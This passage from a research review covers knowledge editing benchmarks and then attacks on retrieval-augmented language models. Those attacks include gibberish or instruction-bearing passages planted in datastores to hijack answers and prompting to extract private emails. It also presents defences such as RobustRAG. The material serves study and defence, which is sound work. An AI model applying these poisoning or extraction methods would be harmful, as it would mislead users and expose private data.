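Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, so the edit works for that subject. The matrix C summarises the vectors of other subjects in a sample of text, and including it limits the side effects on them.

The team edited different layers of GPT-J and asked it questions that required chaining two facts, without letting it write out the intermediate step. The edited fact came first in some questions and second in others.

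| Layers edited | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

They identified three causes of failure. The first is that the model retrieves the first fact in its earlier layers and the second in its later ones, so by the time it has identified the next subject, it may already have passed the layer that holds the edited fact. Choosing a different layer to edit cannot solve this, because the same fact may come first in one question and second in another.

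The problem with later layers is that the subject's vector depends more on the wording of the question. The average similarity between the vectors for an original prompt and a rephrased one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. An edit tied to one vector therefore often fails when someone rephrases the question.

Finally, an edited model can repeat the edited answer when a related question calls for a different one. For example, a model edited to believe that the world's tallest building is the Eiffel Tower may reply "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France" when asked which country the world's tallest building is in. The researchers tested the model again with the intermediate answer, such as "Eiffel Tower", ruled out. After an edit to layer 5, 29.8% of the questions it then got right were ones it had previously missed because it gave the intermediate answer, compared with 3.2% for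 the unedited model.

Copying the fact into six layers raised the average score on the two kinds of question from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the score on a separate test of whether similar facts stay unchanged fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and the model's text became much more repetitive. The experiment is good evidence that a fact's position matters, though copying the fact this way is not a usable repair.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, reached a compatible explanation by tracing which parts of GPT-2 Large affect its answers. For two-fact questions, the model used components in its middle and later layers that it did not use for direct questions. Their method, MCircKE, finds the components involved in a chain and trains small additions to only those components. On the corrected MQuAKE sample, GPT-J scored 59.3% with MCircKE and 23.2% with ROME. It scored 56.3% with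 CaKE, an earlier method that trains the model on practice questions using the new fact. MCircKE uses chains of the original facts to find the components, which may give it an advantage over an editor who does not know what people will ask later.

### The best recent scores

Methods that keep edits outside the model have also improved on MeLLo. GWalk stores the edits as triples and searches them for a matching subject, then a matching relation. If nothing matches closely enough, GWalk returns no edit and the model answers from its training. This avoids many errors like the one about Poland.

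*Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addressed another weakness of MeLLo, which is that one early mistake makes all the later steps wrong. Its method, Tree of Editing, tries several subquestions at each step and continues with the most promising ones. A separate small model checks for contradictions, because a language model tends to favour its own first answer.

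| Method | Model | Test data | Score | MeLLo in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWalk | Llama 3.1 8B | Remastered, 3,000 edited | 71.5% | 2.5% |
| GWalk | Qwen2.5 7B | Remastered, 3,000 edited | 66.7% | 23.1% |
| Tree of Editing | GPT-4o | MQuAKE-CF | 60.8% | 45.3% |
| Tree of Editing | Llama 3 8B | MQuAKE-CF | 53.1% | 30.4% |
| MCircKE | GPT-J | Corrected sample | 59.3% | not tested |

These scores do not give a reliable ranking. On Llama 3 8B, MeLLo scored 30.4% in the Tree of Editing study but only 2.3% in the audit, where the model often failed to follow MeLLo's format. Researchers also use different cases and scoring rules. *ACE* (2025) used only cases that the unedited model already answered correctly. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) distinguishes accuracy per case from accuracy per question, and describes a sample of 2,002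 cases left after removing conflicting ones. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would not give it.

Some of the highest figures need care. The 96.24% reported in *HyperPatch* (Chan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) on the counterfactual cases is a relative improvement over the best competing method, not an accuracy. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports 85.3% on MQuAKE-T with Llama 3.1, but newer models have probably seen many of the real changes in that dataset during training. Without any editing, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 60.8% on the two-fact questions.

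Methods may also be overfitting to MQuAKE, learning its peculiarities instead of a general skill. The auditors pointed out that GLAME, a later method, consults Wikidata, the source of MQuAKE's facts. Another, PokeMQA, trained some of its components on MQuAKE cases outside the usual sample, which use the same 37 relations as the sample. On the auditors' conflict-free set, with the Vicuna 7B model, PokeMQA scored 30.8% on edited cases from the training portion and 3.3% on those from the test portion. GWalk, which involves no such training, scored 62.1% and 44.6%, so the test cases were harder, but probably not by enough to explain PokeMQA's drop.

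Weight editors also do badly when the edits are written as unstructured text instead of triples. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) tested them on a version of MQuAKE in this form. On a Qwen2.5 model, MEMIT and three newer methods averaged between 3.5% and 8.8%, and the best method tested reached 27.3%.

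## Attacks on retrieval systems, privacy leaks and a defence

A retrieval system's datastore is easy to update, which also makes it a target. An attacker may be able to change the system's answers by adding text to the datastore, or extract private text from it by sending the system prompts. Zhong lists adversarial attacks and privacy leaks under robustness, one of three research themes on his home page. He co-wrote a paper on each of these risks in 2023, then helped develop a defence against planted text.

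### Planting passages in a datastore

Almost anyone can add text to sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, and a search system may later index it. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) tested whether an attacker could plant passages that come up for a wide range of questions, including ones the attacker has never seen. Zhong and Ziqing Huang were equal first authors, and Wettig and Chen were co-authors.

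The attacker in this study can add passages but cannot change the existing text, the retriever or the users' questions. The attacker has a copy of the retriever and a large set of typical questions. A program uses these to alter the words of a passage until its vector matches those of many questions. The resulting passages are 50 tokens long and mostly gibberish.

The team attacked five dense retrievers, using Natural Questions (2.7 million passages) and MS MARCO (8.8 million passages). They counted an attack on a question as successful if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. These are the success rates on Natural Questions:

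| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every retriever. ColBERT, which represents each text with several vectors, was also vulnerable. Fifty longer passages reached its top 20 for 20.1% of questions.

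The passages also worked on subjects they weren't made for. The team planted 50 passages made for Natural Questions in eight other collections. The success rate ranged from 69.6% on a collection of arguments to 100% on HotpotQA, and was 94.1% on financial questions. However, the team ran this test only on the original Contriever, the most vulnerable retriever. Passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another, and none worked on BM25, so an attacker needs to know which retriever a system uses.

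Contriever was vulnerable partly because a passage with an unusually long vector scores highly for many questions. When the team capped vector length, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. GPT-2, a small language model, could also be used to separate the gibberish passages from genuine ones almost perfectly. Zhong and colleagues warned that later attacks might evade this detection by using fluent text.

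The success rates measure how often planted passages appear in search results, not how often they change an answer. Gibberish passages would mostly crowd out useful results. But the team also made passages that began with a readable conspiracy claim about chemtrails, and ten of these reached Contriever's top 20 for 59.6% of questions.

### Private text in a datastore

In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023), Yangsibo Huang, Samyak Gupta, Zhong, Li and Chen compared how much private text leaks from a datastore with how much leaks from an ordinary model trained on the same text. They considered a company that offers a public service based on private data. The attacker can send prompts, read the model's completions and see the probability it assigns to a given text, but cannot look inside the model.

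The team used about 500,000 emails from the Enron Corporation as the private data, GPT-2 as the ordinary model, and kNN-LM as the model with a datastore. They counted how many real phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses appeared in the attacker's 1,000 best guesses. They also counted close matches to whole emails among the best 5,000.

| Model | Perplexity on emails | Personal details leaked | Close matches to emails |
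|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, never saw the emails | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, trained on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| kNN-LM, emails in datastore only | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| kNN-LM, emails in datastore and training | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that a private datastore leaks more than an ordinary model trained on private text. This is true for personal details, but the evidence on whole emails is mixed. The kNN-LM that had the emails in its datastore but not in its training data produced slightly fewer close matches than the ordinary model trained on them.

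Personal details were fairly easy to protect because software can find them. When the team replaced them with random public ones in both the datastore and the training text, the leaks stopped and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. The team then used one model to convert the stored text into vectors and another to process prompts. Removing personal details from only the datastore and the prompt model's training text also stopped the leaks, with a slightly better perplexity of 16.24. Cleaning the other model's training text instead left 16 to 23 leaks, because the prompt model also predicts words and can repeat details it has memorised.

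Whole emails were much harder to protect, since there is no simple way to identify everything that might be confidential in them. Replacing the private datastore with public text reduced the close matches from 656 to 561, but raised perplexity to 21.46, worse than the ordinary model trained on the emails. The team then processed prompts with a model that had never seen the emails, which left 54 matches at a perplexity of 31.57. Using the same model to convert the stored text into vectors as well eliminated the matches, but raised perplexity to 33.60. An ordinary model that had never seen the emails was a better choice than either, with no matches and a perplexity of 30.28.

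The study covers only kNN-LM, and its results may not apply to systems that paste retrieved passages into a prompt. However, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), which introduced a different retrieval model called RETRO, had already warned more generally that retrieval models can copy text directly from their datastores.

Zhong had also worked on leaks during training. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model by sending updates, but not their data, to a central server. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, showed that someone who intercepts these updates can reconstruct large parts of sentences from batches of up to 128. Starting from a public model and leaving its word vectors unchanged during training largely prevented this. But federated learning can still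 leak text. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), a single participant recovered other participants' exact sentences from the combined updates, and every sentence it recovered was correct.

### RobustRAG: a defence with a guarantee

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents a defence for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with a provable limit on the damage any attack can do. The proof matters because a defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Chong Xiang and Tong Wu were equal first authors, and their co-authors were Zhong, David Wagner, Chen and Prateek Mittal. The paper appeared at SaTML, a machine-learning security conference, in 2026.

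An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a single planted passage can change the whole answer. The new system, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the results, so a planted passage can directly corrupt only one of the individual answers.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. The result is guaranteed only if the winner's lead among the answers from genuine passages is larger than the number of passages an attacker has planted. In an invented example, RobustRAG uses ten passages, one of them planted, which pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage. Of the nine answers from genuine passages, six are "Everest" and three are "K2". The planted passage can give K2 a fourth vote at most, so Everest wins whatever the passage contains. If the genuine answers were split five to four, the planted passage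 could produce a tie.

Simple voting works badly for free-form answers because it treats "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword only once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. If a keyword must appear in two answers, "Fuji" is discarded when it comes only from the planted passage. The attacker could still save a genuine keyword that would otherwise be discarded, so the team checks the model's answer for every set of keywords the attacker could produce. Another version, better suited to long answers, adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word when it reads each passage separately.

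The certificate guarantees that the answer to a particular test question will be correct whatever the planted passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. It assumes a limit on the number of planted passages, which was one in ten in the main tests. The guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten are planted. Calculating it requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, so it measures how reliable the system is on test questions but cannot be used to check whether a live answer is safe.

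The team tested 100 questions from each dataset and 50 biographies, using passages from Google Search. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with voting for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest. The guaranteed score is the lowest possible average with one planted passage per question.

| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
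|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

RobustRAG slightly reduced ordinary accuracy on questions. The largest loss was 7 percentage points, for the probability version with a different model, Mistral 7B. Putting three passages in each group removed that loss but weakened the guarantee. The quality of biographies fell more. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system.

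For short answers, the guaranteed accuracy is only about half the ordinary accuracy, but RobustRAG did much better against the attacks the team tried. On short-answer RealtimeQA questions, planted instructions made the undefended Llama 2 give the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The keyword version of RobustRAG reduced this to 12% and raised accuracy from 1% to 64%.

RobustRAG is less suited to multi-hop questions, where the answer may depend on facts in different passages. Xiang and colleagues suggested splitting such questions into simpler ones, much as MeLLo does, and applying the defence to each.

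### Newer attacks and defences

The original attack works much less well on newer retrievers. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues tested an improved version on Contriever and seven newer models, six of them built on large language models, in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026). With 50 planted passages, its success rate on Natural Questions was 94.8% for Contriever but 0–21.2% for the others. Some were more vulnerable on HotpotQA, where the success rate reached 43.8% for Linq and 55.0% for BGE-M3. Passages made for one retriever worked on another less than 1% of the time.

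An attacker may care about only one topic. In *TROPT* (2026), ten passages planted among 8 million came up for 72–76% of test questions about Harry Potter. The targets included an OpenAI retrieval model whose weights are not public. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports near-perfect success on a financial dataset against models ranging from Contriever to proprietary ones from OpenAI and Voyage. It found that larger and newer models gave no protection, but that having many documents relevant to the question in the collection helped, because the planted text had more competition.

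Getting a passage into the search results may not be enough to change an answer. Many systems now split documents into short chunks and use a second model, called a reranker, to choose among the search results. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three earlier attacks that try to make a model give a particular false answer. The attacks succeeded 84–96% of the time in a simple system, but only 12–37% of the time in one with chunking and reranking. But an attack designed for these systems succeeded 89–96% of the time. It still succeeded 65–86% of the time against four defences, which did not include RobustRAG.

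This makes guarantees against unknown attacks more valuable. Later tests also suggest that RobustRAG works in practice. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which presents a newer defence with its own certificate, reports that poisoning attacks succeeded 9–24% of the time against RobustRAG's keyword version on Mistral 7B. But Xiang and colleagues calculated their guarantees for Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so these may not carry over to current models.

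RobustRAG also cannot help if planted passages outnumber the useful ones. Xiang's team therefore called for additional defences that keep planted text out of the search results, and *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) presents two such methods.
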